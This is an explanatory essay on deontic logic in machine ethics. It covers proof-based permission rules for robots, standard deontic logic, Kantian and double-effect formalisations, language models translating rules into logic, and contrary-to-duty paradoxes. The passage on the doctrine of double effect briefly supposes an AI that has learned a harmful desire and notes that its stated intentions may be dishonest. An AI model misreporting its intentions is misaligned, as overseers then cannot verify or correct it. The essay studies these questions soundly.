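# Deontic Logic in Machine Ethics and the Case for Trusting Proofs

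## The proposal that robots act only on what they can prove permissible

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that follow moral rules. One school relies on deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its members want people to choose an ethical code, meaning any collection of moral rules and principles, and translate it into logical formulas. A robot would then act only when it could prove from those formulas that the act is permitted. The school also counts software agents as robots.

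In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a moral calculus that would let two philosophers settle a dispute by saying "Let us calculate." Ernst Mally published a first system of logic for such a calculus in 1926, but it made what ought to be equivalent to what is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) recounts. Research began in earnest only after Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper, *Deontic Logic*. In 2005 a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State programmed a deontic logic into a computer and presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* at a symposium of AAAI (2005), the American learned society for AI research. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) set out the general method for readers outside their speciality in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*.

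### The question and the answer

Bringsjord and colleagues expected robots to perform surgery and administer drugs in hospitals, and they noted that robots were already appearing on the battlefield. They asked how people could ensure that such machines always behave correctly. They also made the harder demand that people know ahead of time, through reasons in clear English, that a robot will be constrained by the specific ethical code its overseers chose. A long record of good behaviour would not meet that demand, because the robot could still fail tomorrow. Their argument that proof is a better basis for trust starts from this point.

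An influential answer at the time was that nobody could know this. In the journal version of their paper, Bringsjord and colleagues attribute that answer to Bill Joy, a cofounder and former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* had appeared in Wired in 2000. They describe the pessimists as believing that AI will inevitably produce robots that have tremendous power and behave immorally. Bringsjord titled one reply "The Future Can Heed Us", and in a set of lecture slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), he placed Joy's "We can't" directly before his own solution.

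That solution is a rule. Robots may perform only those actions that someone can prove "ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". The authors unpack it into two conditions:

- The robot takes only permissible actions.
- The robot performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Both conditions leave the choice of morality to the ethical code. The permissibility condition alone would favour a robot that does very little, since standing idle in a corridor is not forbidden unless the code counts idleness as a forbidden action. The obligation condition prevents this, but it is much harder to certify. Bringsjord and colleagues ask that every meaningful action come with a proof that it is at least permissible, but these proofs don't show an overseer what the robot failed to do. To certify the obligation condition,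 somebody has to show that the robot found every obligation that applied to it, which requires checking its whole search rather than any one act. Their stated aim is also more guarded than the rule, since they want a method that "maximizes the probability" of certifiably ethical behaviour.

### Formulas, proofs and countermodels

The authors argued that English could not serve as the robot's working language, because nobody can simply give a machine Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and tell it to comply. Part of that argument is out of date, since language models now take instructions in ordinary prose. But an exact language is still needed, because rules of proof apply only to formulas.

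A formula is a sentence in an artificial language with a fixed grammar. In propositional logic, the simplest such language, letters stand for whole statements, and a few signs combine them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if ... then). Premises are the formulas a reasoner takes as given. In its simplest form, a proof is a finite series of lines, each of which is a premise, an axiom of the logic, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. Logicians write Γ ⊢ a when a proof leads from the premises Γ to the formula a. They write ⊢ a when a can be proved without premises, which makes it a theorem.

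A countermodel is a situation in which every premise is true and the formula in question is false. One countermodel shows that no proof exists, since sound rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The 2006 method uses two programs, a theorem prover that searches for proofs and a model finder that searches for countermodels, so it can give a proof with each "yes" and a countermodel with each "no".

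Sometimes neither program returns an answer. A realistic ethical code needs first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the propositional signs, and no program can settle every question of provability in it. Bringsjord lists this among the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot solve. Some narrower logics have tests that always finish. Von Wright gave his 1951 system a truth-table test of this kind. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes a search algorithm for a family of deontic logics about agents' choices. The algorithm checks for loops, which guarantees that it stops.

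The prover may fail to show whether an act is permitted or forbidden, either because the code has no bearing on the act or because the search ran out of time. The 2006 rule would stop the robot from acting in such cases, since it requires a proof of permission. A laxer rule would let the robot do anything that nobody has proved forbidden. The two rules give the same result wherever the code settles the matter, but they differ in situations its drafters failed to foresee, which are likely to be common in a hospital.

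### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, adds one operator to propositional logic. For any formula a, the formula Oa means "it ought to be that a". Permission and prohibition need no operators of their own:

- a is forbidden when its opposite ought to be: Fa stands for O¬a.
- a is permitted when its opposite is not something that ought to be: Pa stands for ¬O¬a.

Von Wright went the other way round, taking permission as the one undefined notion and deriving obligation from it. SDL itself has three axioms, or more exactly three patterns for axioms:

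- A1: every tautology, that is, every formula that is true in virtue of ¬, ∧, ∨ and → alone.
- A2: O(a → b) → (Oa → Ob).
- A3: Oa → ¬O¬a.

And it has two rules of inference:

- Modus ponens: from a and a → b, infer b.
- Necessitation: if a is a theorem, infer Oa.

Under A2, if a conditional is obligatory and its antecedent is obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too. For example, if it ought to be that any injection given is recorded, and it ought to be that the nurse gives the injection, then it ought to be that the injection is recorded. A3 rules out conflicting obligations, so if something ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be. By the definition of permission, A3 is equivalent to "whatever is obligatory is permitted".

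The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the system using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A world is acceptable relative to a given world if everything obligatory in the given world holds in it. Oa is true in a given world when a holds in all the acceptable worlds, and Pa is true when a holds in at least one. A3 reflects the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world.

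That assumption is hard to reconcile with the phrase "subject to ties and conflicts" in the obligation condition. Suppose two rules of a code conflict in some situation, so that the prover derives both Oa and O¬a. By A3 this is a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction proves every formula. A robot with an inconsistent code would therefore have a valid proof that any act it considered was permitted. Under SDL, the overseers have to remove conflicts before deployment or keep the prover from using them.

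Necessitation is the part that newcomers most often misread, because it seems to allow a step from "this is so" to "this ought to be so". Bringsjord and colleagues warn that the rule applies only to a formula that has been proved. A robot proves many things from premises about its surroundings, but the rule covers only what it can prove from no premises. If necessitation applied to facts, and a patient's chart recorded that the night staff withheld her medication, the prover would derive that they ought to have withheld it. It would likewise derive that every other recorded misdeed was obligatory. Von Wright made the underlying point in 1951 that nothing follows from the performance of an act about whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The rule can apply to theorems because they hold in every possible world, including the acceptable ones.

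The rule that every tautology is obligatory creates empty obligations, such as "it ought to be that the patient either receives the drug or does not". These are harmless for a robot, since nobody can fail to fulfil them. Von Wright, however, could think of no logical argument that a tautologous act must be obligatory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* notes, he rejected the rule but accepted analogues of SDL's other basic principles. The letters in his formulas also stood for kinds of act, such as theft, whereas SDL's stand for statements.

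Under this definition of permission, if a code contains only obligations and prohibitions, SDL can prove an act permitted only if it can also prove the act obligatory, because the premises do not rule out a further prohibition that the drafters left out. A robot that acts only on proved permission would therefore be confined to its duties. To avoid this, the drafters have to write permissions in explicitly or add a general clause permitting whatever the code does not forbid, which in effect restores the laxer rule. Bringsjord and colleagues take the first course, calling for a hospital code that classifies specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory.

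For their own hospital case, with two robots in an intensive care unit, they used a logic of agency. They did not propose to run robots on SDL, which is prone to paradoxes and whose operator O applies to states of affairs without specifying who should bring them about. SDL is still enough to show how the parts of the method fit together.

### From code to verdict

Suppose a ward's ethical code has a single rule, that nobody may withhold pain medication from a patient in severe pain. The overseers choose the rule and state it in English, and someone then has to formalise it. If s means that the patient is in severe pain and w means that the robot withholds her medication, the rule becomes s → O¬w.

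The next component is what Bringsjord and colleagues call an ethics-free ontology. It contains the vocabulary for patients, drugs, actions and times, along with general truths about them, such as that "later than" is transitive. On this ward it includes the statement that a patient who rates her pain at eight out of ten or higher is in severe pain, or h → s. The label "ethics-free" is somewhat suspect, because whoever sets the threshold at eight rather than six decides which patients the rule protects, in a part of the theory that an ethicist may never read.

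The facts of the domain form a separate set. In the authors' example this holds the floor plan of the hospital; here it holds h, this patient's rating. The prover works on the code, the general truths and the facts together. For a real deployment the authors guessed at no more than four million formulas in all. On the ward, three are enough:

1. h (fact)
2. h → s (general truth)
3. s (from 1 and 2, modus ponens)
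4. s → O¬w (code)
5. O¬w (from 3 and 4, modus ponens)
6. O¬w → ¬O¬¬w (axiom A3)
7. ¬O¬¬w (from 5 and 6, modus ponens)

Line 5 establishes that withholding the drug is forbidden, or equivalently that giving it is obligatory. Line 7 establishes that giving it is permitted, so the robot has the proof it needs to give the drug.

Now suppose that the drug is in a locked cabinet. The robot cannot give the dose without opening the cabinet, and the code contains no rule about cabinets. Let k mean that the robot opens the cabinet, and add ¬w → k to the general truths. Permission to open the cabinet still does not follow. The new premise is true of the actual ward, but necessitation applies only to theorems, and the premise is not one, so it need not hold in every acceptable world. The model finder can therefore make all the premises true in a situation where opening the cabinet is forbidden, because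 in every acceptable world the patient gets her drug some other way, even a physically absurd one. It can also make them all true in a situation where opening the cabinet is permitted, so the prover can establish neither Pk nor Fk.

When automated methods reach no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues require the robot to consult its human overseers and to suspend its behaviour while they work on the question. The overseers would have an interactive reasoning system that lets them query provers and model finders and build their own arguments around the results. Here the first countermodel shows the gap. If the overseers accept that the link between dose and cabinet belongs inside the operator, they add O(¬w → k). Axiom A2 and line 5 then give Ok, A3 gives Pk, and the robot may turn the key.

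The robot had already proved that it ought to give the patient the drug, but it stood still and left her waiting. The fallback satisfies the permissibility condition as long as standing still is permissible, and line 5 proves that standing still is impermissible on this ward.

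## Choosing the ethical code

The ward robot's proofs are only as good as the ethical code they start from. Bringsjord and colleagues express "no preferences over ethical theories" and want to supply technology that supports the preferences other people have. The code might rest on utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much good it produces overall, on Kantian ethics, which asks whether everyone could act on the agent's principle, or on divine command theory, which holds that an act is obligatory because God commands it. Overseers may also blend theories by domain, with a utilitarian approach to painkiller doses and a deontological one, based on fixed duties, to mercy killing. Philosophers would write the general principles in English, and ethicists who know the setting would add specific rules.

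The authors are less neutral in their own example. One of the candidate codes is a harsh utilitarian code, under which a robot ought to end a patient's life support so that her organs can save five others. They write that the overseers will "(hopefully!)" have required a benevolent code instead. But the method would work equally well with the harsh code, and the robot would have a valid proof that it ought to end the patient's life. The authors also show how to search for the code that guarantees the best outcome, but someone has to rank the outcomes first.

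### Who chooses, and what happens when they disagree

Leaving the choice to overseers is reasonable, since engineers have no special authority in ethics. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues combine deontological and utilitarian reasoning in a single logic of agency. As computer scientists, they likewise leave it to ethicists to justify the resulting decisions.

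This moves the ethical question without settling it. The 2006 paper mentions "human overseers" and relevant ethicists and computer scientists, but it doesn't specify who appoints them. A hospital has owners, regulators, clinicians and patients, and the patients bear most of the consequences of a bad code. The paper also gives no procedure for resolving disagreement. As a fallback in hard cases, the robot stops and consults its overseers, but this works only if they can agree on an answer.

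Suppose that half of a hospital's committee wants to require a robot to tell a patient's family about her diagnosis, and the other half wants to forbid it. If the engineers enter both rules, standard deontic logic yields a contradiction, from which it can be proved that any act is permitted. If they instead keep each half's code separate and let the robot do only what both codes permit, neither telling the family nor staying silent would be permitted. Ranking one code above the other would produce a verdict, but the ranking is itself an ethical decision.

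Blending by domain has a similar difficulty where domains overlap. A dose of painkiller large enough to relieve a dying patient may also shorten her life. A robot that treats this as a question of dosage weighs benefits against harms, while one that treats it as mercy killing applies a prohibition. Whoever sets the boundary between the two domains therefore decides the case, without guidance from either theory on where to put it.

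In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro distinguishes the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He argues that a good robot ethic must address all three together. On that view, the theory must cover the overseers' choice of code. The neutrality claim seems right about the software, which can work with many ethical codes, but it only partly answers the question of how people can ensure ethical behaviour.

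The authors call their approach "impotent" if people cannot formulate a code for the robot, and they strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. Overseers also can't really choose a theory that nobody can write in formulas, so the free choice that the approach offers them depends on how well the major theories can be formalised.

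### Kantian ethics as a test of reasons

Kant's ethics is an awkward case because its central principle is a procedure for testing rules. An agent asks whether it could will that everyone act on its maxim, Kant's term for the principle behind a proposed act. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim wrote a version of this test in quantified modal logic, which combines "for all" with operators for possibility and necessity.

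They start from the idea that an act always has reasons, so that an agent's plan has the form C ⇒ A: the agent takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for the act A. For an agent a, the plan passes their generalization principle only if

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe what follows, and Poss means that what follows is physically possible. The agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons could still apply, and that it could still act, if everyone with those reasons adopted the same plan. Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan fails this requirement because if everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it.

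The result depends on how the agent describes its reasons. An ambulance driver might turn on the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Described this narrowly, the plan passes, because few drivers will ever be late for that exact reason in the same traffic. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that punctuality is important, and this plan fails because the city would crack down on such use of sirens. People still have to find the right description, and a programmer who chooses the wrong one gets the wrong verdict.

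They add a principle of autonomy, which bars plans that interfere with other agents' plans without informed consent, and a utilitarian principle, which compares only the plans that pass the other two principles. The result is a blend of theories in a fixed order of priority, but a theorem prover couldn't run it yet. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) write in *Taking Principles Seriously* that the same formulas borrow logical notation for precision and do not define a deductive system.

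Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, does define one, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. A maxim in FULL pairs an act with a purpose. The act must remain an effective means to that purpose in a world where everyone with the same purpose acts the same way. In his main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan with a false promise to repay. The test goes through these steps:

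1. Universalise the maxim by putting "every agent" for Karli and "some agent" for Jan. Everyone who wills to have travel money now makes a false promise to someone.
2. Add three background facts. Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money. A promise to repay brings in money only if the person who receives it believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.
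3. Suppose Karli wills the universal law. Then someone makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises, so no promise brings in money. In FULL, whoever wills something also wills what follows from it. Karli therefore wills that her own promise will not get her the money.
4. Suppose she also wills her maxim. Acting for a purpose commits her to regarding the act as a cause of it, so she wills that her promise will get her the money.
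5. No agent in FULL can will both a thing and its opposite. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so the maxim is impermissible.

The approach attracts Olson because these premises don't include the claim that lying is wrong. A code that simply prohibits harm would forbid a surgeon to cut a willing patient unless someone added an exception. FULL applies to an act together with its purpose, and cutting a patient to save her life still achieves that purpose when every surgeon does it. But if everyone murdered rival candidates to get a secure job, the job would not be secure, because others would murder the new jobholder for the same reason.

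But this result depends heavily on the background facts. The last fact in step 2 implies that one false promise, anywhere, destroys belief in all promises. If we add the true observation that somebody once made a false promise, it follows that no promise brings in money. An honest request for a loan then fails the test too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that "for all" and "there exists" cannot express this. He plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most".

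FULL also fits poorly with the 2006 rule. FULL counts a maxim as permissible exactly when the test yields no contradiction. A robot that hasn't learned how lying affects trust will find no contradiction, so knowing less can make more actions permissible. Proving that a maxim is permissible requires showing that no contradiction can be derived. A model finder can sometimes do this, but because FULL contains first-order logic, no program can do it in every case. Prohibitions are therefore much easier to prove in FULL than permissions, but the robot is supposed to have proofs of permission.

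Olson handles the problem of descriptions differently from Hooker and Kim. He leaves conditions out of maxims because people can tailor them to get the verdict they want. This also excludes rules with conditions such as "if the patient is in severe pain". People can still tailor the description of the act. If Karli describes a murder as destroying a collection of cells, the murder may pass FULL, and Olson grants that choosing the proper description probably still takes moral judgement.

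### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about acts that do both good and harm. Roughly, it allows the harm as a side effect but not as an aim or a means, and so it bears directly on the painkiller that shortens a life. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), automated most of it. An action complies when it meets these conditions:

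- C1: the action is not forbidden.
- C2: its net utility exceeds some positive amount γ.
- C3a: the agent intends only the good effects.
- C3b: the agent intends none of the bad effects.
- C4: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather that the situation were different and that it did not have to act.

The formal versions, F1 to F4, use the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is a first-order theory of how events start and end conditions over time, extended with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. F2, for instance, requires the total utility of the conditions the action starts, minus that of the conditions it ends, to exceed γ up to a chosen time horizon. F3a requires the agent to intend at least one good effect, and F2 must still hold when that effect is the only good one counted.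 C5 has no formal version because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

F4 needs a definition of "means". To check whether one effect is a means to a later one, the program deletes every formula that mentions an object involved in the earlier effect. If it can no longer derive the later effect, the earlier one was a means. For example, if a stone hits a window and the window breaks, the program can't derive the break after deleting the formulas that mention the stone, so the hit was a means to the break.

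The program was tested on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people on a track unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. When the program deletes the third person from the switching case, switching still saves the two, so his death is a side effect and the action complies. When it deletes him from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means and the action fails F4.

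| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background theory | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Proof work for F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | complies | fails F4 |

Their prover, ShadowProver, needed a further 0.57 seconds for F1, F3a and F3b in both scenarios together. These times are encouraging for a logic this expressive, but the theories are tiny, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the upper limit guessed in 2006 for a real deployment. They also supplied the agent's duty to save the two people as a premise.

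The definition of "means" is harder to apply in a hospital. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve a common object, which in medicine is usually the patient. Suppose an antibiotic makes a patient nauseous on Monday and clears her infection by Friday. If the program deletes every formula that mentions her, it can no longer derive her recovery. It will classify the nausea as a means to the cure and reject the treatment, although the nausea did nothing to cure her.

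The conditions on intention also restrict which machines the doctrine can govern. The authors imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Although both cars act the same way, only the one without that desire complies. An overseer therefore needs access to the system's intentions. The authors say that verifying a complete black box is impossible, and that asking such a system to state its intentions means relying on its honesty.

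They suggest that the doctrine "rises above" disputes between ethical theories, partly because experiments found that people's choices in moral dilemmas followed it whatever their ethical views. If that finding holds up, the doctrine would be a good candidate for a committee that cannot agree on a theory, though the finding would not show that the people in the experiments judged rightly.

### Divine command

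Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor took up divine command theory, the remaining theory on the 2006 list, in a 2012 book chapter, "The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics". This theory requires less machinery than the other two. The logic needs a way to express that God commands something, and a principle that whatever God commands is obligatory. Nearly all the moral content is then in the list of commands.

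Compiling that list is the hard part. Believers disagree about which texts contain commands and how to read them, and the logic provides no way to settle these disagreements. Commands can also conflict, as when God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son despite a general prohibition on killing. In standard deontic logic, these two commands produce the same contradiction as a divided committee does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord class the theory among the "more exotic" ones in machine ethics, but it illustrates the logic's neutrality, because its proofs would be as valid as those from a utilitarian code.

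### Learning norms from human judgements

The main alternative to writing a code down is to have a machine learn one from people's judgements, and the result can still be an explicit rule that people can read. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson did this for medical cases, as Hooker and Kim's critique describes. In one case a patient refuses a medication that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. On avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons adopted biomedical ethicists' verdict that the system should not notify. The program induced a general principle from a set of such verdicts: a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe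 violation of the duty to do good.

Hooker and Kim object to the data because moral intuitions shift with irrelevant features of a situation. They cite research suggesting that professional ethicists do no better than other people. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they rely on compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions directly, but Kim and colleagues later cited several studies that do. Learned weights can also be odd. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by having an innocent manager jailed. To block this, the violation of her autonomy would need a weight of −10,001, whereas −2 is enough when one person benefits. It is hard to see why her autonomy should be worth more because more people would benefit from violating it.

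The Andersons would keep machines away from cases where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is also a choice, as it was for the robot that stood still while its patient waited for her drug.

Kim and colleagues argue more generally that no set of facts about what people do or approve of implies a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. They still see a role for learning, and propose a hybrid that derives "test propositions" from ethical principles and uses data to check whether they are true. For example, if an ambulance's software uses the siren whenever that would shorten the trip, the generalization principle yields the test proposition that sirens would still shorten trips if every ambulance used them on every trip. Whether drivers would keep making way is an empirical question that a survey or a trained model can address.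 Likewise, software that pulls into traffic without waiting for a gap may pass the utilitarian test only in countries where drivers expect this.

The separation lets an overseer tell whether to question the principle or the data when a verdict looks wrong. It also makes every verdict depend on the data. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes this point about robots' ethical reasoners in general, which may produce unethical behaviour when faulty perception gives them incorrect inputs.

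Some of the hybrid's verdicts also seem to rest on too little data. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that has another car close behind it. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind because it is possible that no collision will occur, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, braking would pass the autonomy test even if a collision were nearly certain. Because only braking passes, they stop there and never apply the utilitarian test, which would consider probabilities.

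Stated principles probably also depend on intuition. Olson introduces Karli's lie as "intuitively impermissible" before deriving that verdict, and the match is his evidence that the formalisation works. Most moral philosophers similarly revise a principle when it gives an appalling result. The practical difference seems to be that people can dispute the premises of a stated principle, while they may or may not be able to do so with a learned one, depending on what the learning program produces.

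### Translating English rules into formulas

Once the overseers have settled on a code in English, someone has to translate it into formulas for a theorem prover. In 2006 a person had to do this, but a language model might be able to do it now. The model might also apply the English code directly, which could make the formulas seem unnecessary.

Even short sentences can be hard to translate into logic. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab gives the example of a commander who tells a robot, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo." A literal translation makes the kit's location depend on whether the robot needs it, but the robot should store the fact that the kit is at bravo.

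Legal codes are a good test because experts have already formalised some of them. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had eight language models translate parts of an Australian consumer code for telecommunications into a deontic logic that allows exceptions. They mention anecdotal reports that an experienced human coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They checked each translation for completeness and each rule for syntax, meaning, the right deontic operator, suitable preconditions and clear names. An incomplete translation loses half its score, and a stricter measure gives zero to anything less than perfect. They call the agreement with expert versions promising.

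Their sample errors would affect a robot in different ways. The code lets a supplier close a customer's complaint only in certain cases. One translation listed the permissions but left out the general duty to keep the complaint open. A robot that acts only on proved permission would still behave correctly, but one that may do anything not proved forbidden could close any complaint. Another translation turned a permission to close the complaint into an obligation, so the robot would close it even when leaving it open would serve the customer better. A third invented permissions that are not in the text. These are the most dangerous for the 2006 rule, because the prover would accept them just as it accepts the real ones.

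*PolicyKG (2026)* reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly labelled 86.9% of 443 institutional rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, compared with 75–85% reported for earlier methods. It mislabelled about 58 rules, and a correct formula requires more than a correct label. Larger models may well do better. On a sample of 50 rules, two other small models scored 88% against Mistral's 84%, a difference too small to be significant.

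*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares translating rules with applying them directly, using 6,232 tasks drawn from US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model either answers in one go from the English or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a separate solver runs. The best score was 44.4% on the hardest tax calculations and 46.6 out of 100 on the hardest housing questions, where the measure was macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

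Neither method was better on every kind of task. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 85.8% of the hard baggage cases right by writing programs and 6.2% by answering directly. On yes-or-no tax questions, it scored 28.7 with programs and 70.0 with direct answers. These subsets were selected for difficulty, and some are small (35 tasks for the tax calculations), so the margins of error are wide. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up statutes as they needed them. This improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while using far more computation.

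Long, cross-referenced rules seem to cause more of the difficulty than single inferences do. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models (2025)* includes short comparison problems about what must or might be true, and for three of the inference patterns, GPT-4o solved every problem. An overseer is therefore more likely to succeed by writing a short, self-contained code than by handing over a tax statute, whichever route the robot takes.

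How the translations fail matters more to the case for formalisation than the main scores do. Dou and colleagues found that writing programs led to more failures in which the program would not run, while direct answers were more often wrong with no sign of error. A failure to run is useful to a robot that can stop and ask. But many programs ran and gave wrong answers, and no solver can detect when its program misstates the law.

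The translation itself is also hard to check formally. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs (2026)* explains why for a related logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. A faithful translation may use different names from the reference version, and the English supplies no fixed model in which to compare the two, so the evaluation uses a language model as judge. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but every proof would then depend on an unproved judgement.

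The main remaining argument for formulas is that they stay fixed. Someone on the ward can compare s → O¬w with the sentence about pain medication, try it on difficult cases and correct it before the robot treats anyone. A model that applies the English directly has to interpret the sentence again for each patient, so an overseer who was satisfied with one interpretation has no guarantee that the next will be acceptable. The robot could reasonably use a language model to draft the formulas, as long as people who understand both the ward and the logic review them. That review is slow, requires expertise and has to be repeated whenever the overseers change the ethical code.

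## Choosing the logic

Even a carefully reviewed set of formulas leaves a robot's verdicts open, because they also depend on the logic in which the prover works. Lokhorst (2011), in *Computational Meta-Ethics*, demonstrated this by experiment. He kept the principles of Mally's 1926 system fixed and combined them with seven different logics of "if ... then". In each combination he used a theorem prover and countermodel finders to test four formulas. Three of them were undesirable:

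- A → OA: whatever is the case ought to be the case.
- OA → A: whatever ought to be the case is the case.
- O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB): if one of two things ought to be, then one of them in particular ought to be.

The fourth formula, OA → ¬O¬A, was desirable, and is axiom A3 of standard deontic logic (SDL). In two of the logics the prover derived all four formulas. In intuitionistic logic, a rival of classical logic, the desirable formula followed, but so did A → OA. Only the logic KR excluded the first three and kept the fourth. Lokhorst adds that a further test, that no purely factual statement should imply an obligation, would have favoured a different logic, R. R is the only one of the seven that passes this test, but the desirable formula does not follow in it. No logic on his list passes all five tests.

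Nobody proposes to run a robot on Mally's principles. The deontic logics that people do propose differ from one another, most sharply in what they imply after somebody has broken a rule.

### Broken duties

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their two conditions do not cover situations that are already immoral. Even a robot that never errs will face such situations, because the people it works with make mistakes. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that these situations are a serious problem for deontic logic. In his example, a man named Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues moved the example to a hospital. Let s mean that Jones performs lifesaving surgery and t that he tells the patient he will.

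1. Os (Jones ought to operate)
2. O(s → t) (it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient)
3. ¬s → O¬t (if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient)
4. ¬s (he does not operate)

Logicians call the duty in line 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has broken another duty. All four lines could easily be true of a real hospital. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction:

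5. O(s → t) → (Os → Ot) (axiom A2)
6. Os → Ot (from 2 and 5, modus ponens)
7. Ot (from 1 and 6, modus ponens)
8. O¬t (from 3 and 4, modus ponens)
9. Ot → ¬O¬t (axiom A3)
10. ¬O¬t (from 7 and 9, modus ponens)

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, so a robot assisting Jones could now prove that any act is permitted, even though the only thing that went wrong was a surgeon missing an operation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that both halves of the contradiction come from "detaching" an obligation from a conditional. Lines 5 to 7 use one obligation to detach another (deontic detachment), while line 8 uses a fact (factual detachment). Each looks reasonable by itself, and many repairs restrict one or the other.

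Simpler repairs don't work well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers dropping axiom A3. Lines 7 and 8 then no longer contradict each other, but A2 and necessitation still let the prover derive Or for any r from Ot and O¬t, so everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as s → Ot restores consistency, but the new formula follows from line 4 alone, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. Line 4 also implies s → O¬t for the same reason, so the formula no longer expresses the rule. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬s → ¬t) has a similar defect, because the new formula follows from line 1.

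SDL can also give strange results without producing a contradiction. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, you ought to apologise if you break it, and you break it. SDL then implies that you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

James Forrester found a tighter version of the paradox in 1984. Its premises are that Smith ought not to murder Jones (O¬m), that if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently (m → Og), and that he does murder him (m). The last two premises give Og. Murdering gently is a way of murdering, so g → m is true by definition. Necessitation then gives O(g → m), and A2 gives Om. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which by A3 contradicts the first premise. This version has no counterpart of line 2 to rewrite.

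Mundane regulations can have the same form. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, discusses rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. Suppose there is a fence. Since a white fence is a fence, SDL reaches a contradiction just as it does for Smith. (Shea-Blymyer's own derivation applies necessitation to the bare fact that there is a fence, which the rule does not allow.)

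### Ranking the worlds

The usual repair is dyadic deontic logic, whose operator takes two formulas. O(B|A) means that B ought to be the case given A. Its preference semantics ranks worlds from better to worse, whereas SDL only divides them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(B|A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds among those where A holds.

The surgery rules become O(s|⊤), O(t|s) and O(¬t|¬s), where ⊤ stands for any tautology and so imposes no condition. The following ranking makes all three true:

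| Rank | Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

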